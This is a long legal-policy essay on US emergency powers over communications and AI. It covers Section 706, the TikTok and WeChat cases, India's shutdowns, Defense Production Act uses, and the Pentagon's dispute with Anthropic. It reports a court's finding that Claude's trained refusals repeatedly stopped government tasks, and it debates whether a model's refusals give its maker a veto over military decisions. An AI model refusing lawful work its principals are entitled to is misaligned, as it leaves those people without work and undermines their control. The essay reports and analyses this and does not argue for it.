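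The government must pay owners when it uses or controls their equipment. An owner who thinks the amount is too low gets 75 percent of it and can sue for more. The section doesn't require payment for closing a facility. Anyone who willfully disobeys an order faces up to a year in prison, or up to 20 years if they meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) objects that the Act does not define "war" or "national emergency" narrowly enough to constrain a president, who can act with "zero Congressional oversight". The oversight claim is overstated for wire communications, because Congress reserved the power to end presidential control of them by concurrent resolution. But it is nearly right since *Chadha*, which held legislative vetoes unconstitutional.

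Congress added the wire power on January 26, 1942, seven weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. President Roosevelt had already issued an order on the use and control of radio stations on December 10, 1941, and President Truman revoked it in 1947. In 1951 Congress made clear that the radio power covered devices an enemy could use for navigation. The section now also has a more ordinary use as the basis for rules on emergency alerts to phones and televisions, according to FEMA's *Section 706 of 47 U.S.C. 606, Priority Communications*.

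### Could a president use it to close internet services?

In Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat to shut down the internet?*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, reads "radio" in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 as including mobile phone networks and "wire" as including the internet. A Senate committee took a similar view in 2010, understanding the section to let the president "shut a network down", according to *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?*. But the committee was promoting a cybersecurity bill that would have created new emergency powers, and those powers would seem milder if the president already had a stronger one.

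The Act defines wire communication broadly, to include cables and the facilities and services that go with them. The optical fiber linking a data center to the outside world easily fits this definition. The chips inside are a harder case because they mostly calculate, and little of their work is sending messages. The president would therefore have a better claim to cut a data center's links than to stop a training run inside it. Cutting the links would take a chatbot offline, but a training run whose data were already on site could continue.

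The president would also need a threat of war. An AI-driven attack by a hostile state on the power grid might qualify, but an American company's loss of control over its own model would not. He could use the radio power, which has looser conditions, to close the mobile networks through which many people reach AI services, but this would also stop them from calling an ambulance.

If such an order reached the Supreme Court, the government would have a stronger textual argument than it had for tariffs, since the section expressly mentions "closing" a facility. The challengers would answer that Congress had telegraphs and telephones in mind in 1942, and that it would have to use clearer words to grant a power over most of modern life. A court would probably be more willing to uphold an order against one link carrying an attack than one against every internet provider in the country.

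Former Representative Anna Eshoo of California proposed limits on this power in a bill that Congress did not pass. *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, her office's summary of the bill, notes that the internet is decentralized and can't be shut down as a whole, but that Section 706 could still allow orders to internet providers. According to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary*, any action would have had to respond to an "imminent and specific threat" to life or national security and be the least restrictive way to do so. The president would have had to notify congressional leaders within 12 hours.

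### The 2020 orders against TikTok and WeChat

President Trump used IEEPA, which requires a foreign threat but not a war, to act against two Chinese apps. He had declared an emergency over foreign communications technology in May 2019. On August 6, 2020, he cited that emergency in orders against TikTok, a video app with over 100 million American users, and WeChat, a messaging and payment app with 19 million. He argued that China's government could use the apps to collect Americans' data, censor content and spread disinformation. The Commerce Department had 45 days to decide which transactions to ban.

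TikTok complained that it had received no warning and no chance to respond. Ellison (2021), in *Trust the Process?*, argues that the Constitution requires a president to give such a company notice, at least the unclassified reasons, and a chance to respond before using emergency powers to shut it out of the economy. The WeChat order, however, declared that prior notice would make its measures ineffective because people can move funds instantly. That reason justifies freezing a terrorist's bank account without warning, but it does not fit a messaging app, which cannot move 19 million users out of reach overnight.

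The department published its lists on September 18. App stores would have to stop offering both apps, and other companies would have to stop hosting them and carrying their traffic.

Congress limited the president's power over communications and information under IEEPA. As Casey and colleagues recount, the act never covered personal communications that don't transfer anything of value. Amendments in 1988 and 1994 also barred the president from regulating, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "information or informational materials", such as publications, films, CD-ROMs and news wire feeds.

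In *TikTok Inc. et al v. Trump et al* (2020), Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the first TikTok ban on September 27, hours before it took effect. The government argued that it was restricting only deals between businesses, not what users sent each other. Nichols replied that the ban was meant to reduce the number of American users to zero, so it at least indirectly regulated their videos and messages. The government also argued that users' messages had value because they made TikTok more attractive. Nichols observed that by this reasoning a personal letter would lose its protection because it brings business to the mail carrier.

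The government's best argument was that if the exemption covered TikTok, a hostile state could dominate the country's data services and the president could not use IEEPA to stop it. Nichols conceded that there was "something to this argument" but found no support for it in the statute.

The WeChat case was decided on First Amendment grounds. One plaintiff, Elaine Peng, ran a mental health charity for Chinese speakers and used WeChat to reach more than 400 people, many of them elderly or with little English. She had tried to move them to other apps and mostly failed. In *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020), Judge Laurel Beeler of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that China's activities raised serious security concerns. But she found that the government had offered "scant little evidence" that banning WeChat for everyone would address them, and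 that it could have taken a smaller step, such as keeping the app off official devices. Beeler blocked the ban on September 19, the day before it was due to start. She did not find that the plaintiffs were likely to win under IEEPA, so the two judges disagreed, at least on the evidence before them, about how much the statute's exemption for personal communications helped the challengers.

Judges stopped the orders after 44 and 52 days, and no ban ever took effect. The tariffs lasted much longer, partly because the government can refund a tariff, whereas courts treat even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable.

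A third court, in Pennsylvania, ruled against the TikTok restrictions. In December Nichols blocked the rest of them, reasoning that they were meant to stop data such as text and video from reaching China and propaganda from reaching the United States (ASIL Insights (2021)). President Biden withdrew both orders in June 2021, before any appeals court had ruled, so the decisions don't bind other judges, though they are useful guides to IEEPA's exemption.

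### A law from Congress that the president did not enforce

Congress passed a separate law on foreign-controlled apps in April 2024. It gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, 270 days to sell the American business, or app stores and hosting companies would have to drop the app. For other companies, the president has to go through a public notice and reporting process before applying the law to them. The law doesn't depend on an emergency declaration, so IEEPA's exemption did not apply.

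The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law on January 17, 2025, in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. The Court assumed that the law burdened speech but held that protecting the data of 170 million users was an important aim, unrelated to what users said on the app. It also stressed the "inherent narrowness" of its decision because it was ruling quickly on new technology.

The national security interest that had failed to justify an emergency order was therefore enough to support a statute. The statute was also better designed, since it let TikTok survive under a new owner. However, the Act came more than three and a half years after the first order.

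The law took effect on January 19, 2025, but the government did not enforce it. *A TikTok Ban Timeline* (Bernard, 2025) reports that TikTok went dark for about 14 hours and came back after Trump, who was to take office the next day, promised that companies would face no penalties for helping it. The statute allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified progress toward a sale. Trump ordered one delay after taking office and at least two more by June. A joint venture took over much of the American operation in January 2026, a year after the deadline.

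Attorney General Pam Bondi made the legal argument in letters to technology companies. In her letter to Apple, *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025), she wrote that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with the president's constitutional duties and that the Act is "properly read not to infringe" his core national security powers. The Justice Department also said it was "irrevocably relinquishing" its claims against companies that had served TikTok, according to the ABA Journal. A Lawfare commentary described these promises as legally shaky and unlikely to bind a future administration.

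In 2020 Trump cited national security to try to ban TikTok without clear authority, and in 2025 he cited it again to keep the app running despite a clear law against it. Presidents often choose which violations to pursue, and a sale was probably better for users than a ban, but Congress had already decided how much delay to allow. A statute on dangerous AI models could also go unenforced if a president wanted a deal with the developer.

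### India's internet shutdowns

Indian officials cut off the internet far more often than officials in any other democracy. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 134 shutdowns in India in 2018, 121 in 2019, 109 in 2020, 106 in 2021, 84 in 2022, 116 in 2023 and 84 in 2024. Most affected a district or a state, and many stopped only mobile data, but most Indians get online that way.

The legal grounds were "public emergency" or "public safety", terms from the Telegraph Act of 1885. Rules from 2017 required a written order with reasons, normally issued by the top official in the national home ministry or a state one. A committee then had five working days to check whether the order was lawful. All three members were senior civil servants, so the executive was reviewing its own orders.

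The leading case came from Kashmir, where the authorities cut phone and internet service on August 4, 2019, a day before the government revoked the region's special constitutional status. Anuradha Bhasin, the executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, sued because her journalists could not work. The government did not give the Supreme Court all the orders it had issued, which made it hard for the judges to review them.

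In *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* (2020), India's Supreme Court held that the constitution protects speech and business conducted over the internet. It required officials to publish every shutdown order so that people could challenge it, and each order had to be necessary and proportionate. The Court ruled out indefinite shutdowns and told the review committees to look at continuing ones every seven days. But it left the decision to restore Kashmir's internet to the officials who had cut it. Fast mobile internet returned only in February 2021, eighteen months after the shutdown began.

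Compliance has been poor. In December 2021 a parliamentary committee reported that neither the telecommunications department nor the home ministry kept records of shutdowns. In *"No Internet Means No Work, No Pay, No Food"* (2023), Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian rights group, found that 18 of India's 28 states had shut down the internet at least once in the three years after the judgment, and that 11 of those had not published their orders. Of the 127 shutdowns they studied, 37 were meant to stop cheating in exams.

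Officials have reason to worry about violence, since mobs killed people over false rumors about child kidnappers that spread on WhatsApp in 2017 and 2018. A shutdown may slow such a rumor, but it also stops the police from correcting it online. The government had used shutdowns for years without studying whether they work, and the parliamentary committee recommended such a study.

The government wrote some of the Court's demands into its rules. In November 2020 it limited each order to 15 days, and in November 2024 new rules required officials to publish orders with their reasons. It is still the case that officials can issue another order when one expires and that civil servants review the orders.

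### Are model weights, outputs and research protected?

A president who tried to use IEEPA to stop AI models or research from crossing the border would face the law's exemption for informational materials, which courts relied on in 2020 to block restrictions on TikTok. The exemption would probably protect research papers most strongly, and model weights and made-to-order outputs least.

A developer could argue that weights are informational material because they are a file of numbers and the exemption applies regardless of format. Anyone can download openly posted weights much as they would a book. The government would reply that people run weights rather than read them. The few software cases that Casey and colleagues report favor the government. One court upheld a rule that excludes export-controlled software from the exemption. Another refused to protect source code that people used to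 make cryptocurrency transactions, although an appeals court later reversed that decision on other grounds.

Treasury rules on Iran exclude material "not fully created and in existence" when the transaction takes place, and an appeals court upheld the rule in the case of a man who marketed chemical engineering software to Iranian entities. TikTok passed this test because users can film a video before they post it. A chatbot writes its answer only after someone asks, so the rule might exclude every output it produces for a customer in a sanctioned country. The government could also turn to export controls, which became an issue in the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

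IEEPA's exemption for informational materials protects advice written for a particular foreign client less clearly than a finished safety paper, which is plainly a publication. In a 2025 lawsuit over sanctions on the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, the government emphasized that IEEPA can't be used to ban informational materials. But the plaintiffs complained, in a brief published by the ACLU (2025), that the government would not clearly concede that the exemption covered their own work for the prosecutor. An AI researcher who helped a sanctioned foreign laboratory test its model might face the same uncertainty.

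The First Amendment applies whichever statute the president uses. Two appeals courts held around 2000 that encryption source code can be speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. That reasoning is harder to apply to model weights, because a person can learn little from reading a trillion numbers. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. But users have their own right to receive information, which the Supreme Court acknowledged in the TikTok case. An order shutting down a chatbot with millions of users would therefore probably raise a First Amendment question even if the chatbot had no rights.

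The answer is much clearer for research. An order that bans publishing test results on a certain model restricts speech because of its subject, so the government would have to prove that the order was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The TikTok law had to meet an easier test because its aim, protecting data, was unrelated to what users said.

### When an order silences the people who could check it

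Suppose the government declares an emergency because a model can supposedly help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and forbids anyone to publish tests of that model. The order would stop a researcher from posting the model's recipe, but it would also stop others from reporting that the recipe doesn't work or that a simple filter blocks it. Legislators and judges would then have only the government's account when deciding whether the emergency should continue.

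Beeler could call the evidence against WeChat modest because the users were free to submit their own evidence. If a secrecy order had covered everything known about the app's data practices, she might have had little choice but to trust the government. Officials can also frighten researchers into silence without a formal ban. Under Hungary's falsehood offense, people faced prison even for presenting true facts in a misleading way. A scientist who doubted an official AI warning might stay quiet under a similar law.

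A serious reply is that some technical details are dangerous and nobody can recall them once they are public. A working method for breaking into hospital computers can cause harm within hours, long before a court could hear arguments. For this reason, security researchers usually report a flaw to the software's maker first and publish after an agreed period, often 90 days. A government that enforced a similar delay on publishing details of a model's most dangerous capabilities would be requiring what many researchers already do voluntarily.

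In 1979 a US federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war, while wrongly blocking it would only limit the magazine's freedom to publish. But the writer had worked largely from public sources and interviews, and the government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. The judge's concern was reasonable, but the order could not keep the information secret because other people could work it out themselves.

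An order could forbid researchers to publish a working attack for a fixed number of weeks but let them say that they had found one, how serious it was, or that the official claim was wrong. This would withhold the method, which is usually the dangerous part, without hiding the conclusions the public mostly needs. IEEPA already lets the government show classified evidence to a judge in private. Researchers would need the same opportunity to submit restricted results that contradict that evidence.

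This division will not always work. Sometimes people can figure out where to look just from learning that an attack is possible. Officials may also label a finding dangerous when it is only embarrassing, for instance because it shows that an agency ignored a warning. The agency that declared the emergency should therefore not make the final decision about what researchers must leave out.

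## The Defense Production Act applied to AI, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to demand information that the government needed from AI developers to judge the dangers of their models for itself. Congress had passed the law in 1950 to supply American forces in the Korean War. President Trump later used it to pay for power lines and coal plants. In February 2026 his defense secretary threatened to use it against Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, to make the company supply the military without its usual restrictions.

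### What the Act lets a president do

The Act's strongest powers are in Title I. The one used routinely is the priority order, which puts a government contract ahead of a company's other orders. If a manufacturer has promised chips to a cloud company and then receives a priority order from the Pentagon, it must fill the Pentagon's order first if it can't deliver both on time.

Title I also lets the president make a company accept a contract it doesn't want and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defense. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the government rationed aluminum and copper this way during the Korean War and redirected medical supplies during the pandemic. But he cites James Baker, a law professor and former military appeals judge, who found that presidents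 had barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Courts have therefore said little about its limits. Anyone who willfully disobeys a Title I order faces up to a year in prison.

Title III lets the president offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to companies that expand production of something needed for the country's defense. Companies can refuse these offers.

Section 705 of Title VII lets the president demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony when "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act. It expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

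Most of these powers don't require a declared emergency. The president only has to consider an order necessary or appropriate for national defense, which the Act defines to include energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. But to control how a material is distributed across the civilian market, the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet defense needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. Rationing AI chips among all American buyers would require such a finding, but an order to a single developer probably would not.

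The Act was once even broader. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that in 1953 Congress let four of the Act's seven titles expire, including the powers to set prices and wages, settle labor disputes and requisition property. Truman's lawyers had called the requisition procedure too cumbersome during the steel dispute. Without that power, a president can't use today's Act to take a company's data center, but may be able to order the company to sell computing time.

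### Three short renewals

The Act has had a sunset clause from the start, and Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals. Congress, deadlocked over the budget, did not renew it before it expired on September 30, 2025, and most of the Act lapsed for about six weeks. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies could not issue new priority contracts during the lapse, though they could arguably still place priority orders under contracts that already had that status. Section 705, which contains the power to demand information, stays available for two years after the rest of the Act lapses, so the government kept that power throughout.

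Congress has renewed the Act three times since then, for a few months each time. A November 2025 law revived it until January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). In December, the annual defense policy act extended it to September 30, 2026. The third renewal was part of a stopgap spending law, which the Senate passed 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Trump signed it on September 2.

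That law extended the DPA only until December 11, 2026, the day the stopgap funding runs out. The text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) changes only the Act's expiration date. At the end of November, Congress had still not agreed on what would follow the stopgap, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). The Act is in force in early December but will lapse within days unless Congress extends it again, most likely in another stopgap.

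None of these votes made legislators look closely at the Act. All three renewals were small parts of much larger laws, two to fund the government and one on defense policy, so a member who objected to the Act would have had to vote against the whole package. About six months before the September renewal, the Pentagon had threatened to use the Act in a way no court had considered, and Congress renewed it without saying whether that was allowed.

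In April 2026, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the Defense Production Act until 2031 and rewrite parts of it. The Senate had no matching bill by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

### Biden's reporting rule

Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. One part, discussed above, used the hacking emergency to propose rules for cloud companies with foreign customers. Another part relied on the DPA to have the Commerce Department collect reports from any American company that was training, or planned to train, a very large model. The company had to describe the training, say who held the model weights and how it protected them, and hand over the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something harmful.

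The order set provisional reporting thresholds, which the Commerce Department could change. Companies had to report on a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). No publicly known model had used that many when Biden signed the order. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Companies also had to report the existence and location of any computing cluster in a single data center that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

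A cluster of that size would have needed roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the leading AI chip of the time, each performing about 10^15 operations per second. The two thresholds fit together:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds

A million seconds is about 11.6 days. No training run uses a cluster at full speed, because chips wait for data and for each other. At 40 percent of the maximum, a good rate for a large run, the same cluster would need about 29 days. So the order's reporting rule covered any cluster that could train a reportable model in about a month.

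Neither threshold would have been enough alone. A company whose cluster ran at a tenth of the threshold speed would not have had to report the cluster, but could still have reached 10^26 operations in 116 days at full speed, and would then have had to report the model. With the cluster threshold, officials could learn who was able to start a large run before anyone had started one. If companies had reported only finished work, a month-long run could have been over before the government heard of it. Under the rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024, companies would therefore have filed quarterly reports that included their plans for the next six months.

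Critics argued, reasonably, that Biden had overreached by setting up a permanent system of safety oversight that Congress had never voted for. Congress wrote the DPA to get goods such as tanks and steel made. In 2023 there was no shortage of AI models, the government wasn't trying to buy any, and the reports were about whether models were safe. The order had no end date, and the Commerce Department could lower the thresholds without asking Congress.

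The best defense of the order is that it was used only to collect information. No company had to change a model, delay it or get permission to release it. The Commerce Department had used section 705 for decades to survey defense suppliers. The order's stated purpose was to ensure the availability of "safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense. A government that relies on a product has a reason to ask whether it works and whether a foreign spy could steal it.

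No court ruled on whether the Act authorized the order. The order probably had a sound enough legal basis, since section 705 is broadly worded and covers studies of industry. It is harder to defend as a use of the Act for its intended purpose, because a standing duty to hand over safety tests every quarter looks much more like regulation than like a study of industrial capacity, such as a survey of how many chips the country can make. But it was mild as overreach goes, and the reports dealt with a real problem, since without some duty to report, officials depend on what a developer chooses to tell them about its model.

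Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finalized its proposed rule. Biden had created the reporting system less than fifteen months earlier, and neither president needed a vote in Congress to act.

### An energy emergency declared the same day

Also on January 20, 2025, Trump declared the national energy emergency that agencies later used to keep coal plants open. He warned in the order that the energy shortage would worsen because of the energy needed "to power the next generation of technology". Another order, in April 2025, named AI data centers as a cause of the growing demand for electricity.

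A year later Trump combined the emergency with the DPA. On April 20, 2026, he signed five determinations under Title III, covering petroleum, natural gas, coal, the power grid and large-scale energy infrastructure. *Presidential Determination No. 2026-09* (2026), on large-scale infrastructure, repeats the emergency order's finding that inadequate energy is an "unusual and extraordinary threat". *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (2026), on the grid, adds that foreign adversaries have exploited the country's weaknesses. Sheridan Express, a local news blog, described the infrastructure determination as including data centers, although its title mentions only energy.

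The determinations make projects eligible for federal money. They don't order companies to do anything, as the law firm Foley & Lardner points out in *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* (2026). Title III normally requires the president to make certain findings and notify Congress before buying or subsidizing anything, and it requires an act of Congress to spend more than $50 million on a single shortfall. Trump's determinations waived these requirements, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Invokes War Powers, Issues Determinations on Energy Grid* (2026). The Act allows such a waiver during a declared national emergency, or if the president finds that the shortfall would severely impair the country's defense. The energy emergency therefore helped, but Trump could have waived the requirements without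 it by making that finding.

The money came from $1 billion that Republicans in Congress had set aside for the DPA in July 2025, with no further instructions in the statute. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists where some of it went. The Energy Department set aside up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants and up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in Oakland, California. It offered up to $50 million for transmission lines serving Virginia and West Virginia, and $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York that New York state officials had opposed. In October, a few weeks before the midterm elections, officials announced several of the projects alongside Republican candidates in close races.

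Supporters can make a fair argument for much of this. AI data centers need a lot of power, new lines and plants take years to build, and the armed forces use the same grid as everyone else. The president was also spending money that Congress had approved for this law, and Roll Call reports that legislators had energy projects in mind. In 2019, by contrast, Trump used the border emergency to spend more on a wall than Congress had granted.

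The projects fit the emergency only loosely. A coal export terminal, for example, adds no electricity at home. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs orders to boost domestic energy production via Defense Production Act* (2026) reported that Trump signed the determinations while the war in Iran was pushing up fuel prices. The officials who announced the projects talked about household bills as well as security. Cheaper energy is an ordinary government goal, not a defense emergency. The Act's only test of relevance is "national defense", and the president decides what that includes, so nobody had to show that a given project would relieve the shortage.

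The effect on AI was also indirect. None of these projects is a data center, and a new transmission line serves homes and factories too. The administration used emergency law partly to help AI grow, but it is too early to tell whether any model was trained sooner as a result. DPA funding may grow much larger. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027, more than twice what Congress had given all DPA programs since fiscal 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most of the purposes it listed were military, such as missiles, munitions and critical chemicals.

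### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 that barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that within 180 days all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use." Anthropic refused to drop its two limits.

On Tuesday, February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and said he would invoke the DPA unless the company agreed by Friday. Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth probably meant Title I, and calls this an "enormous escalation" from Biden's demand for reports. Republicans had already called that demand overreach. Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the DPA doesn't apply to AI at all, but it didn't settle what the government can order under the Act.

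The Pentagon has a serious case. Decisions about war belong to officials whom voters can remove, acting under laws that Congress can change, and nobody elected Amodei. A missile's manufacturer doesn't approve its targets. Commanders also need to know before an operation starts that their tools will work, and a supplier that can object partway through is a weakness, even if it means well. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

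One answer is that the Pentagon had agreed to the limits and could have bought a different model. Several of Anthropic's competitors had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms. Another is that "any lawful use" is only as strict as the law, and Congress has passed few rules on autonomous weapons or AI surveillance. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should write them, which would take the decision away from both the company and the Pentagon. That seems right as a long-term solution, but it did not help either side in a dispute with a three-day deadline.

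### New terms or a new model

In Rozenshtein's analysis, the threat's legality depends on whether the government would have demanded the same Claude without the contractual limits or required Anthropic to retrain it to stop refusing certain tasks. The underlying legal question is whether the DPA can force a company to supply something it doesn't already make. Some agencies have long assumed that it can, but Baker thinks Congress would have had to state this clearly, and it didn't.

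If the government demanded a change of terms, it could argue that the product would stay the same, since the weights and abilities would not change. It could also cite the president's power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could answer that its limits are part of the service and that it sells Claude to nobody without them, so the Pentagon would be asking for a new product. The regulations on priority orders help Anthropic a little, because they let a supplier reject a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can override that rule. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power favors the government but doesn't guarantee that it would win.

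Forced retraining would be much harder to justify. A retrained model looks like a new product, and the regulations normally let companies refuse orders for items they don't supply. The government's best textual argument is that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. But under the major questions doctrine, some judges are reluctant to find such a large power in unclear words. Forced retraining would also raise a First Amendment problem if choosing how a model behaves is expression, which courts have not decided. Rozenshtein compares this to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge refused, finding that Congress had chosen not to grant that power. The comparison is imperfect because the FBI relied on a general law about court orders, while the DPA is explicitly about compelling companies.

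Deleting the contract restrictions, the easier demand, might not have satisfied the Pentagon. Anthropic trains some of its restrictions into Claude, so the model could still refuse a task after lawyers had deleted the clause prohibiting it. If officials wanted to be certain that Claude would do whatever they lawfully asked, they would eventually have needed Anthropic to retrain it, and their legal case for requiring that was weakest.

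A company that receives a DPA order would probably obey under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and ask a court within days to block it. Hegseth would not have needed to win in court if the threat alone had made Anthropic give in. Anthropic refused, and by Friday the government had apparently dropped the idea of using the DPA.

### The supply chain designation

On February 27 Hegseth instead declared Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security. Trump had just told every federal agency, in a social media post, to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would have applied to Amazon and Google, which supply the computers that Claude runs on.

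Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, found several problems with the government's actions against Anthropic. The laws on supply chain risk let the Pentagon control its own purchases and its contractors' work for it, but not whom those contractors deal with in their other business. When the government wanted comparable restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei, Congress passed a statute. The only earlier publicly reported use of the supply chain powers was against a Swiss security firm with reported Russian ties. Trump's instruction to the other agencies had no apparent statutory basis.

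They also pointed out that the government had contradicted itself by treating Claude on Tuesday as so important that the Pentagon might compel Anthropic to supply it, and on Friday as too dangerous to use. A defender could reply that the two claims are consistent, since a military is most exposed when it depends on a supplier it can't control. That is a sensible reason to look for another supplier, but a less convincing reason for urgent action, because Hegseth gave the military six months to stop using Claude. According to The Wall Street Journal, American forces used it in strikes on Iran hours after Trump announced the ban.

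### Two courts and two statutes

The Pentagon based the designation on two separate laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It won in one and lost in the other. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for the company, finding that its products were not a meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

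On September 25, the D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result on the other designation, upholding it by a vote of two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case name uses the administration's new title for the Defense Department. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation already under way overseas.

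Anthropic had maintained in February that its two limits had never affected a government mission. The judges also counted everything else that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse, so their statement and Anthropic's could both be true. But most AI developers train their models to refuse some requests, and under the court's reasoning any of these developers might be a supply chain risk if an official finds the refusals inconvenient enough.

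The wording of the statutes probably explains part of the difference between the rulings. One law, which applies only to the Pentagon, defines the risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", an odd description of an American company openly disputing its contract. The law before the appeals court, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. Endrias and Rozenshtein had argued that Congress meant foreign threats in both laws, but the text of the 2018 law is easier to extend to an American company.

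The 2018 law also contains a small emergency power. An agency must normally warn a company and hear its reply before excluding it, but can act first when there is an "urgent national security interest". The Pentagon acted first, and the court found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond afterwards. It also rejected the retaliation claim on the grounds that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its public support of AI regulation.

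The ruling is narrower than Hegseth's announcement in February. It supports limits on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), but it doesn't stop Amazon from renting computers to Anthropic.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that companies would otherwise risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would rehear the case. In three major cases since 2018, the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive. In June, the government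 had acted against Anthropic again, under export control law.

### Would a narrower Act have stopped any of this?

The Biden and Trump administrations used the DPA for very different aims. The term "national defense" was broad enough to cover monitoring AI developers, subsidizing the energy supply and threatening to take a company's product on the government's terms. Because the Act does little to limit the president's purpose, the power he chooses matters more than the reason he gives. Biden's choice required some paperwork from companies, Trump's spent taxpayers' money, and Hegseth's would have taken away Anthropic's control over what its model does.

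The House bill would let the president use the priority powers in Title I only to address a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. Hegseth's threat would then have required a declaration. That is a weak barrier, because Trump could have declared a new emergency or perhaps cited the existing one on hacking. Still, he would have had to name an emergency in public and defend the connection in court, neither of which the present Act requires.

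The bill would not restrict a reporting rule like Biden's, because its new conditions apply only to Title I. It would loosen the law on subsidies by removing the requirement for an act of Congress above the spending threshold. It would also let officials below the president make the necessary findings.

Congress could deal with the Anthropic dispute more directly by answering Baker's question in the statute. It could say whether a DPA order may require a product that a company doesn't sell, and whether a model without its safety training counts as such a product. Elected legislators would then have made the decision, even if they chose to allow such orders. If they prohibited them, the next company threatened with one could safely ignore the threat.

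## The June 2026 order that shut down two Anthropic models

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so within hours it turned both models off for everyone. Both were back within three weeks. The US government had restricted exports of AI chips for years, but it had never used export controls to cut off access to a model, and it did so without anyone declaring an emergency.

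### Eighteen days in June

On June 2, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to show the government their most capable models before release. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, officials would have up to 30 days to check the models for advanced hacking abilities and other national security risks. The order expressly created no license or permit requirement.

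Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organizations for defending against hackers. Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards. US officials had helped test these before the launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)).

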